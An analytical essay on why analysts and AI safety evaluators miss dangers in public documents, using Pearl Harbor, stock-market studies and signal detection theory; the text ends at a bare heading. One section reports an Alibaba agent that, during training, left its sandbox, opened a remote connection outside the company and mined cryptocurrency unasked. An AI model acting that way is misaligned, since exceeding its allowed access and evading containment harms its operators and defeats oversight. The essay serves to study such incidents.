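# Why safety communities miss the implications of public information

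## The steps from a public document to a response

Warning means noticing an approaching danger and telling someone who can do something about it while there is still time to act. Governments keep intelligence staffs for this. Regulators and public-health reviewers do it as part of a wider job, and AI safety researchers and evaluators, who study how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm, now do it in their own field. Much of the information these people use is public, such as scientific papers, company reports, patents and official filings. Intelligence officers use the term "open-source intelligence" for analysis based only on information that anyone may lawfully obtain.

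People can have a document and still miss its implications. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an AI model named R1. This shocked American policymakers, who had assumed that China could not produce globally competitive AI at scale, but it did not shock most AI researchers. Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026), in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, point out that Chinese papers, patents and commercial activity had shown the progress as it happened. They attribute the surprise to two failures. Officials too seldom talked to the researchers who had the better picture, and China-watchers did not imagine that engineers without the most advanced chips would compensate by tailoring their software to the chips they had. An official who has never heard of the papers needs an introduction to someone who reads them, but an official who knows the papers and still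 believes that only better hardware counts needs a different remedy. Langan Riekhof and Lin's account does not establish how much each failure contributed.

### From missing secrets to misread evidence

The American study of warning grew out of the surprise Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, and most of the people who wrote about it were practitioners. Proctor (2024), in *The Warning Renaissance*, describes a literature of policies, manuals, procedures and reflections. In the late 1940s, amid the Soviet blockade of Berlin and other Cold War scares, analysts began to list the kinds of activity that might precede an attack. After North Korea's invasion of the South in June 1950 caught intelligence agencies largely by surprise, an interagency Watch Committee began meeting weekly to review the signs. Grabo, who spent thirty years as a warning analyst for the Department of Defense and worked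 for the committee throughout its existence, tells this history in *Warning Intelligence* (1987).

Grabo also writes that in many crises, intelligence agencies had plenty of information but assessed it badly. She thought people were usually wrong to blame failed warnings on missing or late secret information and to conclude that agencies must gather more of it, faster. Even some apparent failures to gather information began as failures of judgment, because agencies don't send aircraft to search for a fleet they don't expect.

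Several scholars have explained intelligence failures by causes other than a missing secret. Wohlstetter (1962), in *Pearl Harbor*, reconstructed what officials knew before the attack and concluded that they had the relevant materials along with "a plethora of irrelevant ones" (quoted in Zarate and Sokolski, *Nuclear Heuristics*, 2009). Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, attributed the major failures mainly to the psychology of leaders and argued that no reorganisation could prevent them. Heuer (1999), in the opening chapter of *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a collection of articles he wrote for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986, ranked the workings of the human mind among the most important obstacles to accurate analysis. Jervis (2010), in *Why Intelligence Fails*, re-examined the CIA's errors over the Iranian revolution and Iraq's supposed weapons programmes, and judged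 that better analysis would have made the agency less certain but would not have led it to fundamentally different conclusions.

These writers disagree about whom to blame, and the field never entirely stopped attributing failures to missing secrets. Jervis counts Iraq as also a failure of collection, because the evidence was scattered, ambiguous and often misleading. The research also relies heavily on disasters. Proctor notes that most of the case studies concern surprise attacks, and that many examine a single attack in depth. Jervis concedes that his own book has this problem, since someone who studies only failures cannot tell whether the supposed cause was also present in successes. The field is therefore useful for understanding how people go wrong with evidence in front of them, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often they do.

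### Facts and what they imply

A finding is a passage or result in a public document that bears on a danger. Its strategic implication is how it changes who can do what, how soon, or what protection people need. For example, if the finding is a method for getting more out of an older chip, the strategic implication is that a country without the newest chips may catch up sooner than planners assumed. This implication may appear nowhere in the paper.

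A reader can miss a danger because she does not know the relevant fact, or because she knows it but does not see what it implies. Either way, the danger surprises her, but the two failures need different remedies. More documents will help a reader who lacked the fact but will do little for one who already knew it. They may even make things worse for her because, as Grabo observed, the volume and repetition of data can impede analysis, particularly in a fast-breaking crisis.

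A warning failure is harm or surprise that available evidence pointed to, without a timely and adequate response. Jervis distinguishes two meanings of "intelligence failure". Events may turn out differently from the estimate, or the work may fall short of what one can expect of good intelligence. A careful analyst can fail in the first sense without failing in the second, because the best reading of the evidence is sometimes wrong. A bad outcome counts as a warning failure only if something in the record pointed to it. This is hard to judge afterwards because of hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more foreseeable than it was once it is known. Successful warnings are also hard to identify, because nothing happens when a warning works, and Grabo remarks that one can rarely prove that the forecast averted the disaster.

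### Who writes the documents, and for whom

Scientists write research papers for other specialists, to establish a result and let others build on it. A danger may follow from the result, but spelling it out is seldom the point of the paper. Technical reports come from the organisation that built a system. Its engineers write them largely to show other engineers and prospective customers what the system can do, often with no outside review before release. In a system card, an AI developer reports a model's tested capabilities, risks and safeguards. Customers, outside researchers, officials and journalists may all open it, and the people who write it work for the company whose product they are describing. Filings exist because a law or an agency demands them: a disclosure to investors, say, or the safety data behind a new drug. Companies write them for an official who will check them against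 a rule. (Patent applications belong here as well, although the applicant has chosen to seek the patent.)

The person who most needs a finding is often not the reader its author had in mind. Langan Riekhof and Lin write that papers, patents and international commercial activity provide "ample early warning" of new technologies, and that the fundamental challenge is sorting through them for the consequential ones. That seems right for noticing that a technology has arrived. But they also suspect that the greatest risk may lie in the unplanned uses people find for it. An author cannot report a use they have not thought of, so readers have to work out such uses themselves as well as sort through the documents.

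### One finding through five steps

Several writers have described warning as a sequence of steps. Proctor reports a CIA account in which a threat emerges, agencies collect and analyse its signals, somebody communicates the result, and decision-makers work out how to react. The CIA calls this a "fragile chain", in which a break at any link can cause failure. The steps differ somewhat for public documents, since the information is not secret. Somebody must read the finding, flag it as worth attention, interpret it, combine it with other facts, and pass it on to a person who can decide how to respond.

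In a hypothetical case, a developer publishes a 140-page technical report on a new AI model and lets anyone download the model. A table on page 112 gives results for a compressed copy, small enough to run on one good desktop computer. It keeps 94 percent of the full model's score on a test of finding flaws in the software that controls pumps and valves. The engineers present the compressed copy as a way to save memory, but it also lets people use this ability on their own computers, where no company can watch for misuse or close their accounts. Until now, they had to rent it from a company with a data centre, which could do both.

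The reading step fails if no suitable person gets to page 112, because the finding is then missed before anyone can misjudge it. Journalists stop at the summary, and the evaluators look up the headline scores and go on to the next release. Specialists in industrial control software would notice the name of the test, but they do not read AI reports.

Suppose an evaluator reads the table, thinks the 94 percent is respectable engineering, and moves on without making a note. This is a failure of flagging. If she flagged all of the dozens of similar tables in the report, her colleagues would soon stop looking at her flags. Every reader has a threshold for how strong evidence must be before she flags it, and this evaluator's was too high for this table.

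Suppose she does flag it, and writes to her team that compression now reduces performance very little and that the model will be cheaper to run. Her message is accurate, but she has missed that a safeguard everyone relied on depended on the model running in a data centre with an owner. She has interpreted the finding as news about costs, perhaps because compression results have always been about costs. Heuer's work on mindset, the settled expectations through which an analyst interprets new evidence, deals with this kind of mistake.

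A better memo would say that account monitoring no longer covers the ability. Even so, the danger may look remote until somebody reads the memo alongside a water regulator's filing, which shows that 300 small utilities run the control software in question and install security updates about once every eighteen months. The regulator's staff know the filing but have never heard of the model, while the evaluator's team knows the model but not the filing. Each group has interpreted its own document correctly, but nobody has combined the two.

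The last step is to pass the analysis to someone who can act on it. Suppose the evaluator finds the filing, understands its implications, and posts a careful analysis to a mailing list of other evaluators, who agree with it. None of them can make a utility update its software. Or her analysis reaches the regulator, but as the ninth item in a digest or a month after the utilities have set their budgets. Grabo held as an axiom that a warning is useless if it stays among analysts, and that the decision-maker must receive it, know that he has received it, and trust its source enough to act. Proctor (2023), in *(Re)defining Warning*, found that the same themes recur across decades of definitions: warning is a communication, it must be timely, and it must persuade. He cites John Bird, a former US National Intelligence Officer for Warning, as saying that a warning that comes too late is not a warning.

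People can disagree about whether a warning has to persuade. According to Proctor, the handbook of the Defense Warning Network, the Pentagon's warning apparatus, takes the more modest view that a successful warning enables a decision, including a decision not to act. On that view, the evaluator has done her job if the regulator understands the danger and declines to spend the money. If an attack follows, the case is still a warning failure because the response was inadequate, but the fault lies entirely in the decision, not in the reading.

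If each of the five steps succeeds roughly 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, a finding has only about a 33 percent chance of getting through all of them. Making one step perfect raises that only to 41 percent. If three readers work separately, each with a 33 percent chance, there is about a 70 percent chance that at least one succeeds. But these calculations assume independence, among both the steps and the readers. Three evaluators with the same training will tend to skip the same appendix, and a reader who believes that compression is a matter of cost is less likely to open page 112, to flag the table and to interpret it correctly. The steps also don't always run in order. Betts describes analysis and decision as interacting, and an official's question may send someone back to the report. The five steps are most useful for asking where a given case went wrong, which may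 be at several of them.

### Where the comparison with intelligence work holds

Much of the comparison between intelligence officers and people who read system cards is sound because it is about how people think and work. Jervis thought it would be surprising if intelligence officers reasoned in radically different ways from everyone else, and the same is true of people who read system cards. Both groups face more material than they can absorb and must convince someone who is busy with other work.

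The comparison with intelligence work is weaker on concealment. Jervis calls intelligence "a game between hiders and finders", in which the hiders usually have the easier job. An attacker hides his preparations, and his intentions may be known to only a few people and change quickly. Knowing that he might be deceiving you lowers the value of even accurate information. An AI developer that publishes a result is usually not hiding it. The developer does choose which tests to run, which results to print and how prominently, so a reader has reason to be wary of omissions, but anyone can check the number on page 112. There may also be no enemy whose intentions the reader must work out, since Langan Riekhof and Lin note that technological disruption can occur without human intention. These differences make the reader's task easier than the spy's, and a reader who misses an implication usually can't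 blame concealment.

Responsibility also differs, though less than it first appears. For 25 years the Watch Committee was the recognised centre of American warning, while separate agencies kept their own duties, and after 1975 a National Intelligence Officer for Warning eventually came to direct the effort. No single office is responsible for reading public AI documents for danger, but the United States has since abolished the warning officer's post too. Proctor reports that the intelligence scholars John Gentry and Joseph Gordon attack the arrangement they say replaced it, in which every analyst is supposed to be a warning analyst. The economist Thomas Schelling had already raised a similar worry in a foreword to Wohlstetter's book, quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018). He counted among the sources of surprise the dangers "that everyone assumes somebody else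 is taking care of".

Outside readers also cannot order the collection of more information. A study published by the CIA lists the main components of the intelligence process as requirements, collection, analysis, product and dissemination. Before analysis begins, somebody can state what the analysts need to know, and an analyst in doubt can ask for another photograph or source. The evaluator with the compression table cannot require the developer to supply more data. She can write and ask how the compressed copy does on other tests, and since this model is free to download, she can run them herself if she has the money and skill. If a developer keeps its model on its own servers, she may be able to do neither, and she has to rely on the published table unless a regulator with legal powers takes an interest.

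## Findings that few readers reach

Readers who could recognise a danger in a public document may never reach the relevant page. Whether they do depends on where the finding appears, the document's title, summary, length and language, and whether people already follow the author. Readers may also skip a report because they assume someone else has read it thoroughly.

### Nine weeks on page 15

On 31 December 2025, a large team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba posted a technical report on training AI agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps by running programs and using software tools. *Let It Flow* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the infrastructure the team built and ROME, a model they trained with it. They posted a revised version on 4 January. Section 3.1.4, on page 15, opens with an account of something that went wrong.

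Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations coming from the team's training servers. Some looked like attempts to get into the company's internal network, and others looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team at first assumed an ordinary security problem, such as a badly configured traffic filter or an intruder, but the violations kept recurring at irregular intervals over several runs. When the engineers compared the firewall's timestamps with their own records, they found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The logs also showed the agent starting the steps that led to the traffic.

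In the case that struck Wang and colleagues most, the agent opened a remote-access connection to a computer outside the company, which can bypass controls on incoming traffic. They also found that processors meant for training were being used to mine cryptocurrency. They report that nobody had asked for these actions, that the tasks did not require them, and that they took place outside the "sandbox", the sealed-off environment meant to contain the agent. They then reviewed all the logs and sorted the unsafe behaviours into categories. For use in later training, they wrote tasks with hidden security traps and examples of an agent completing such tasks safely. They close the section by calling for "sustained community attention to this phenomenon".

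The attention came in March, after Alexander Long, head of the AI research firm Pluralis, described the passage on X as an "insane sequence of statements buried in an Alibaba tech report", according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026). Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*, an early news story published on 7 March, called the paper "new", although it was 66 days old. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) brought the story to a general audience two days later. On 10 March, a columnist in the Australian newspaper The Age wrote in *The curious case of the AI bot that went rogue* (2026) that the researchers had made "an almost cursory mention" of the incident.

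### What stood between the passage and its readers

The report's title is a string of puns on rock and roll and does not suggest an accident.

The abstract of *Let It Flow* covers infrastructure, a training algorithm and test scores. Its one reference to safety is a reassurance that the team's procedures for preparing data come "with built-in verification of safety, security, and validity". In the introduction, the team also credits its "strong sandbox isolation". A safety researcher who read only the first three pages would have thought these engineers had their agents well contained. The incident appears under the heading "Safety-Aligned Data Composition", among several other headings about data, in a report whose appendix starts on page 34.

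Readers who discussed the paper online in March mostly blamed this placement. One described the passage as an anecdote in the safety section of a capabilities paper (a paper about making models more able) from one of the less famous AI companies, and added that most people gloss over such sections because most are boilerplate. That seems right. At two minutes a page, 34 pages take over an hour, so reading a hundred such reports a month would take nearly three working weeks. Readers have to skip something, and sections that are usually boilerplate are a sensible choice. Unfortunately, a section that reports an incident can have the same heading as a routine one.

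The team's reputation probably mattered too. Alibaba is well known, but the title page credits the "ROCK & ROLL & IFLOW & DT Joint Team", and the report doesn't list its authors until page 33. People who choose their reading by who wrote it would have learned little from the title page. Reputation is a fair guide to whether a research result will hold up, but a worse guide to where accidents get reported, since any team with enough computers can have one, and a less careful team may have more.

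The team wrote in English, so language cannot explain the delay, though it does keep English-speaking readers away from much other Chinese material. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, publishes short English summaries of Chinese articles. One digest, *Big wins for Qwen and open-source* (2026), covers 29 January to 9 March, most of the period in which the ROME passage went unnoticed. Its subjects include rocket failures and chipmaking machines. Such digests are useful, but their readers depend on what the editors pick, and a two-sentence summary will rarely have room for something on page 15.

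One of the March readers found it hard to believe that nobody had seen the passage earlier and taken it in. In January, the same thought could have been a reason not to look. Schelling's worry about dangers that everyone leaves to somebody else applies to reading as well, and a little arithmetic shows how much it can cost. Suppose ten evaluators each have a 20 percent chance of reaching page 15, independently of one another. The chance that at least one gets there is about 89 percent. If each of them relaxes because nine others are on the case, and the individual chance drops to 5 percent, the joint chance falls to 40 percent. Three evaluators reading at the original rate would do better, at 49 percent. (This is one argument for assigning each document to a named reader.)

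Even a public record of an incident is weak evidence that anyone has studied the source. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor of AI incidents. Its entry on ROME, *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling*, is dated 7 March, so it appeared at the same time as the press coverage. An AI system wrote the entry's explanation of why the case counts as an incident, and that explanation discusses a wrongful-death lawsuit, deleted emails and AI-powered toys without mentioning ROME.

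### How much readers missed

It is hard to judge how serious this miss was, because in Section 3.1.4 Wang and colleagues do not give the number of incidents, the tasks the agent was working on or the amount it mined. The columnist in The Age complained of "scant details".

Even the identity of the model is uncertain. Wang and colleagues attribute the behaviour to reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful attempts, and The Block, Axios and Semafor all took the agent to be ROME. But the passage appears in the report's section on preparing data and begins with the team generating example runs. Elsewhere, the team explains that stronger models, including Claude and a large version of Alibaba's Qwen, produced many of the runs ROME learned from. Some readers therefore suspected that one of these models was responsible. If so, the strategic implication would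 be rather different, because the behaviour would have come from a model that other people were already using rather than an experimental one still in training.

The motive is even less clear. The team calls the events "instrumental side effects" of tool use under reinforcement learning. The Block explained this as the agent deciding that more computing power and money would help it complete its tasks. That would fit an old concern in AI safety, which Semafor mentioned, that a capable system will find resources and survival useful whatever its goal. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* instead describes the mining as a route to a higher reward that training happened to find, without any conscious choice, and describes the trigger as unclear. Wang and colleagues endorse neither explanation. Sceptics online also suggested that an employee or an outside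 attacker had done the mining, or that the team had made the episode up.

A follow-up statement then appeared on X, and readers attributed it to Alibaba. According to the statement, the model was investigating abnormal processor use on a server as part of a security audit. It then went beyond its instructions and decided to simulate a cryptocurrency miner to create a suspicious process for the scenario. If this is accurate, the mining was closer to a bungled exercise than to an attempt to get money. An agent that fabricates the evidence it is supposed to investigate is still worth knowing about, but that is a different danger from the one in the headlines. The statement does not explain the connection to an outside computer.

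So the community may have missed something important in January, or something fairly minor. The delay mattered either way, because the community could have asked the team two months earlier which model, which task and why. The team says ROME was already in production use when the report came out. It is also possible that a few evaluators read page 15 in January, thought it too vague to act on, and told nobody, which an outsider couldn't distinguish from nobody having read it.

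### Readers with money at stake

Share prices give a better record of when people respond to a document. On Sunday 3 May 1998, the New York Times ran a front-page story about two drugs that had worked against cancer in mice. In *Contagious Speculation and a Cure for Cancer*, Huberman and Regev (2001) studied what happened to the shares of EntreMed, the small biotechnology company behind the drugs. The shares had closed on Friday at about $12. On Monday they opened at $85 and closed near $52, which added nearly $490 million to the company's market value, with 12.3 million shares outstanding. They stayed above $30 at the close for the next three weeks. Yet the journal Nature and several newspapers, including the Times itself, had reported the result the previous November, more than five months earlier.

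It would be a mistake to conclude that the experts had missed it. David Steinberg, an analyst who followed the company, had already rated the shares a buy, with a target price of $22. After the jump, he told Strickland of the trade publication BioWorld that they had probably "gotten ahead" of themselves. Some buyers may also have been betting on other people's attention. *Biotech Stocks Ride Roller Coaster of Publicity*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that investors on internet message boards correctly predicted that the front-page placement would sharply raise the price the next morning. The story also included endorsements that an investor might reasonably have treated as news, such as the Nobel laureate James Watson's statement that the scientist behind the drugs would cure cancer in two years.

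The EntreMed case is good evidence that prominence affects how many people respond to a finding, and how strongly, even when the finding has hardly changed, but it is poor evidence about specialists, the readers a safety community most depends on. It also resembles the ROME case in that the finding reached a wide audience together with a more dramatic interpretation than the original evidence supported.

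Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2020), in *Lazy Prices*, come closer to testing professional readers, and they used far more documents. They searched the complete history of US corporations' quarterly and annual filings for changes in language and construction. They then calculated the returns from buying shares in companies that had not changed their reports and betting against companies that had. The best version of this strategy earned 1.88 percentage points a month more than standard risk models would predict, or over 22 percent a year. Changes in the annual reports also predicted later earnings, news announcements and bankruptcies.

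Cohen and colleagues found no effect on prices when the filings came out, and they suggest that investors were not paying attention to the changes. Companies must file these documents on a known schedule, and many people are paid to follow them. But someone who has seen the same paragraphs year after year tends to skim them, much as readers of AI papers skim safety sections, and to miss changes in the wording.

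The evidence is indirect, though, because Cohen and colleagues inferred inattention from prices and did not observe anyone reading. Some investors may have seen the new wording but not understood what it meant, which would be a failure of interpretation. An average over many filings also doesn't show whether a particular change matters. Still, the result suggests an easy way to find passages worth reading, by having a computer compare this year's text with last year's. Evaluators could do this with successive system cards from one developer, though it would not have helped with a first report on a new model, which has no earlier edition.

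### Searching for something rare

Even if an evaluator opens every report, most will contain nothing of the kind she is looking for. A low base rate, meaning that few of the documents contain what people are looking for, seems to make them worse at finding it.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) tested this with an artificial version of airport baggage screening, in which people searched images for a target. When the share of images containing the target fell from 50 percent to 1 percent, people missed it four times as often, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Researchers have found similar results with tasks as simple as looking for a T among Ls. Untrained people can miss 40 percent or more of targets that appear in 10 percent of images or fewer, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. If the same fourfold ratio held for technical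 reports, an evaluator who would miss 10 percent of important findings when half the reports contained one would miss 40 percent when only 1 percent of reports did. The experiments don't directly support applying the ratio to reports, but they make it unsafe to assume that diligence is enough.

Training does not remove the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of it in radiologists and airport security officers, and in drivers, who are less likely to notice road hazards when hazards become rare. Targets are rare in real screening. Breast screening in North America finds three or four cancers per thousand women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, and *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the rate for airport baggage well below 1 percent too. Radiologists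 miss as many as 30 percent of targets and baggage screeners as many as 95 percent, but these figures don't isolate the effect of rarity, because some targets are hard to see however common they are.

In older vigilance experiments, people watched for signals that appeared only briefly, so a moment's distraction was enough to miss one. A medical screening image, like a page of a report, stays available until the radiologist or reader moves on, but people still miss rare targets when they could have kept looking.

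Psychologists have several explanations for why people miss rare targets. Someone who has repeatedly answered "nothing here" may start giving that answer too quickly, out of habit. People may also raise their threshold for reporting a target. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses to drifting attention, based on an experiment in which 60 members of the public searched for targets present in either 10 or 50 percent of images. All three problems could affect an evaluator on her fortieth safety section. Shorter sessions might reduce mind wandering, but they would do less to correct a threshold that had become too high.

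Reports are probably harder to search than luggage. The people in these experiments knew what they were looking for, whereas an evaluator in January 2026 could not have pictured the ROME incident. They were also shown every image, while readers of the report may have skipped page 15 because it looked dull. But reports offer some help that X-rays don't, since they have headings and readers can search the text for words such as "unauthorized" or "firewall".

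Wolfe and other researchers later tried seven changes to the task, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together, but only one raised the detection of rare targets. They inserted short bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback, and the improvement carried over to the long stretches with rare targets and no feedback. An organisation could do something similar by slipping reports with known dangerous findings into an evaluator's pile. But the bursts also led people to report more targets that weren't there, and when evaluators read reports, each false alarm would take up a colleague's time.

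## Telling signals from noise

An evaluator who reaches the right page still has to decide whether anything on it deserves a colleague's time. Most passages that look odd have an ordinary explanation, and she can't follow up all of them. In warning research, a signal is evidence that points to the coming event, and noise is irrelevant or misleading evidence. The two can be hard to tell apart before the event. In a passage that Zarate and Sokolski reprint, Wohlstetter found that many signals which later looked like plain warnings of Pearl Harbor were, in December 1941, "not merely ambiguous but occasionally inconsistent with such an attack".

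### Pearl Harbor before the attack

On 7 December 1941, aircraft from six Japanese carriers attacked the US Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii, leaving 2,403 people dead or missing. Admiral Husband Kimmel commanded the fleet, and Lieutenant General Walter Short commanded the Army forces responsible for protecting it in harbour. American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages, but not its main naval code. Most of the evidence was therefore secret, but officers still had to work out what it meant, as readers of public documents do.

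Correll (2016), writing in Air Force Magazine, lists the main signals and who received each one. In the most suggestive message, which the Americans had decoded by early October, Tokyo asked the Japanese consulate in Honolulu for the exact positions of ships in particular parts of Pearl Harbor. Kimmel, who never received the message, later complained that it strongly implied an air attack. It does imply one to a reader who already has air attacks in mind, but navies routinely spy on each other's ships, and a staff officer in Tokyo who only wanted to know which battleships had sailed could have asked the same question.

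More signals came in the first week of December. Japan's naval forces had changed their radio call signs twice within a month, American listeners could not find the Japanese carriers, and Japanese embassies and consulates had orders to destroy most of their codes. All this pointed to war, but not to Hawaii in particular. Japan would have had the same reasons to burn papers in Honolulu if it was about to invade Malaya. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) reports that the Office of Naval Intelligence took the carriers' silence to mean that they were in their home ports.

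Much of the noise around the Pearl Harbor signals was accurate evidence of other attacks. The Navy Department sent Kimmel a "war warning" on 27 November. OLLI at George Mason University's *Pearl Harbor Warnings* reproduces the text, in which the department predicts a landing in the Philippines, Thailand, the Kra Peninsula or possibly Borneo, based on the number and equipment of Japanese troops and the organisation of the naval task forces. These were sensible grounds, and Japanese aircraft did strike the Philippines nine hours after Pearl Harbor.

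Even on the morning of the attack on Pearl Harbor, each signal had an innocent explanation. *The Three Missed Tactical Warnings That Could Have Made a Difference* (Frank, 2021) describes how the crew of a minesweeper reported a periscope near the harbour entrance at about 3.20 a.m. The destroyer Ward searched, found nothing, and dismissed the sighting. About three hours later the Ward sank a small submarine and radioed a report, but the duty officer at fleet headquarters wanted verification before he sounded a general alarm. At 7.02 two privates at a radar station saw the largest echo they had ever seen. The lieutenant who took their call was there only for training. He knew that American B-17 bombers were due from the mainland on nearly the same bearing, and he took no action.

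Hawaii had also been through several alerts that came to nothing. In late July the War Department told Short to take precautions because the United States was about to impose economic sanctions on Japan. Short ordered a full alert and called it off after several days, according to *The Pearl Harbor Attack*, a chapter of the US Army's official history. On 16 October the Navy warned Kimmel that Japan might soon attack, but the War Department disagreed and told Short to expect no abrupt change in Japanese policy. On 24 November the Navy warned of a surprise move "in any direction". A Honolulu newspaper headline on 30 November read "Japanese May Strike Over Weekend", but no attack came that weekend.

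After the warnings of 27 November, Short chose the lowest of his three alert levels, which covered only sabotage and unrest. He later gave three reasons: he feared sabotage most, he had no information about an outside attack, and he could not train his troops properly at the higher levels. He did not mention the July alert, so there is no good evidence that it made him more reluctant to order another. Kimmel, who had about fifty long-range patrol planes, decided to get them ready for war rather than wear them out on partial searches. That morning he had asked his war plans officer about the chances of a surprise raid on Oahu, and the officer answered "none". A higher state of readiness was certain to disrupt Short's training and wear out Kimmel's planes, and the danger it would guard against seemed remote to both men.

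### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory is the mathematics of telling signals from noise. Engineers developed it in the 1950s to work out how a receiver should pick a faint signal out of static, and psychologists soon applied it to people. When a reader flags a finding, it is a hit if the finding matters and a false alarm if it doesn't. When she passes over a finding, it is a miss if the finding matters and the right call if it doesn't.

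Counting an analyst's right answers is a poor way to judge her when important findings are rare. A note in *Analysis, War, and Decision* repeats a story about a man who worked in the research department of the British Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950. Every year worried colleagues told him war was coming, and every year he denied it. He reputedly boasted that he had been wrong only twice, but those two errors were failing to predict the world wars.

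Signal detection theory distinguishes between a reader's ability to tell reports that matter from harmless ones and her willingness to flag a report. Suppose she can score each report by how alarming it seems to her. The scores for harmless reports form a bell curve, and the scores for reports that matter form a second curve of the same width, centred higher but overlapping the first. Her sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two centres in standard deviations. If d′ is 0, she cannot tell the two kinds of report apart. If it is 2, the average report that matters seems more alarming to her than about 98 percent of the harmless ones. Her threshold is the score above which she flags a report. She can change it whenever she likes, but she needs better evidence or more knowledge to raise d′.

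The best threshold depends on the base rate and on the costs of the two errors. Let p be the probability that a report matters, given what she has read in it. Let M be the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm, and assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Passing over the report has an expected cost of p × M, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. She should therefore flag it when the odds that it matters, p/(1 − p), exceed F/M. By Bayes' rule, these odds equal the odds before she opened the report multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable its contents are if it matters than if it doesn't. So she should flag the report when the likelihood ratio exceeds

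threshold = (number of harmless reports ÷ number that matter) × (F ÷ M)

Suppose an evaluator with a d′ of 2 reads 2,000 reports a year, of which 4 matter. That is 499 harmless reports for each one that matters. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, her threshold should be about 0.5. If it is only 100 times as bad, her threshold should be about 5. The table shows her expected results for a year, with those for a d′ of 3 for comparison.

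| Cost of a miss (false alarm = 1) | d′ | Threshold | Hits, out of 4 | False alarms, out of 1,996 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.5 | 3.6 | 513 |
| 100 | 2 | 5 | 2.3 | 71 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.5 | 3.8 | 204 |
| 100 | 3 | 5 | 3.3 | 42 |

A threshold of 0.5 is surprisingly low, because it means she should flag some reports whose contents are nearly twice as probable if the report is harmless as if it matters. Her colleagues would receive about ten flags a week, and only about one in 140 would be worth having. At the higher threshold, they would receive one or two a week and about one in 32 would be worth having, but she would miss nearly half of the reports that matter.

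The lower threshold can do more harm than flagging nothing. If a miss is only 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, and each false alarm counts as 1, a reader who keeps the threshold at 0.5 causes a total harm of about 549 a year, compared with 400 for a reader who flags nothing.

At a given d′, moving the threshold reduces one error only by increasing the other. Raising d′ to 3 reduces both, as the last two rows show. The radar call on 7 December illustrates how sharing information could raise d′. The privates did not mention that the echo meant at least 50 aircraft, and the lieutenant did not mention that he expected only about a dozen. If either side had given its number, they could have told the two explanations apart, however cautious the lieutenant was.

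The threshold also depends on what happens after a flag. Frank estimates that a battleship's crew needed eight to ten minutes to reach battle stations at sea, and that even twice that would have been fast enough on 7 December if the radar contact had triggered an alarm. Such an alarm takes little effort, so weak evidence is enough to justify it. If one of the evaluator's flags only asks a colleague to spend ten minutes on a page, then 517 flags take about 86 hours a year, or roughly two working weeks. The colleague may also know something she doesn't, so the second look can improve discrimination. Briefing a minister on each flag would require stronger evidence.

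In *Cuba and Pearl Harbor*, a later paper that SKMurphy quotes, Wohlstetter recommended preparing a finer range of responses so that officials can match what they do to how unsure they are. Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, uses Pearl Harbor and the 1973 Arab-Israeli war to argue that waiting for clear evidence instead is dangerous, and that the category of "unambiguous" warning gives policymakers a false sense of security. In terms of the theory, policymakers who wait have set a threshold that the evidence may not reach in time.

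### What false alarms do to later warnings

In the formula, the five-hundredth false alarm does as much harm as the first. In practice, people stop responding to an alarm that is usually wrong (alarm fatigue). Schelling's list of the sources of surprise, also in SKMurphy's extracts, includes "the alarm that has gone off so often it has been disconnected" and the watchman who knows his superior will scold him if he gets higher authority out of bed.

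Alarm fatigue can cancel out the benefit of a low threshold. Suppose the evaluator's colleagues get so tired of her 513 false alarms that they open only half of her flags, chosen at random. They will see 1.8 of the 3.6 important reports she caught. With the higher threshold she would have caught only 2.3, but her colleagues would have seen all of them if they still opened every flag.

If one flag in 140 is worth having, her colleagues can reasonably expect little of the next one. But they may treat all her flags alike and skip the findings she is nearly sure about along with the marginal ones. She could reduce this problem by saying how strong she thinks each finding is, as long as she doesn't call them all strong.

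Israel in 1973 is a well-known case of a warner losing credibility. According to a note in Betts's *Analysis, War, and Decision*, Israel's commanders thought an attack more likely in May, when none came, than in October, when one did. The chief of staff, General Elazar, had been wrong in May. He complained that he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers, and in October, when he was right, he could not persuade his colleagues. This account rests on what the scholar Michael Handel told Betts privately. It illustrates how false alarms can erode trust, but it can't show how large or common the effect is.

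Some of the false alarms held against a warner may have been correct warnings. The same work cites the historian Avi Shlaim, who pointed out that an attacker may cancel his plans because a warning has removed the advantage of surprise. The analyst's prediction then turns out wrong, and people trust her less because her warning worked. Schelling thought that Japan would have called off the raid if the fleet had not been there. If Kimmel had taken his ships to sea in time, the record might show only that he had interrupted training for an attack that never came. Similarly, if a developer withdraws a model because of an evaluator's warning, the harm she predicted will not happen, and somebody may later cite the case as proof that she exaggerates. An organisation that judges its readers only by what happened next will tend to punish them for some of their best warnings.

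### A model of the last ten days

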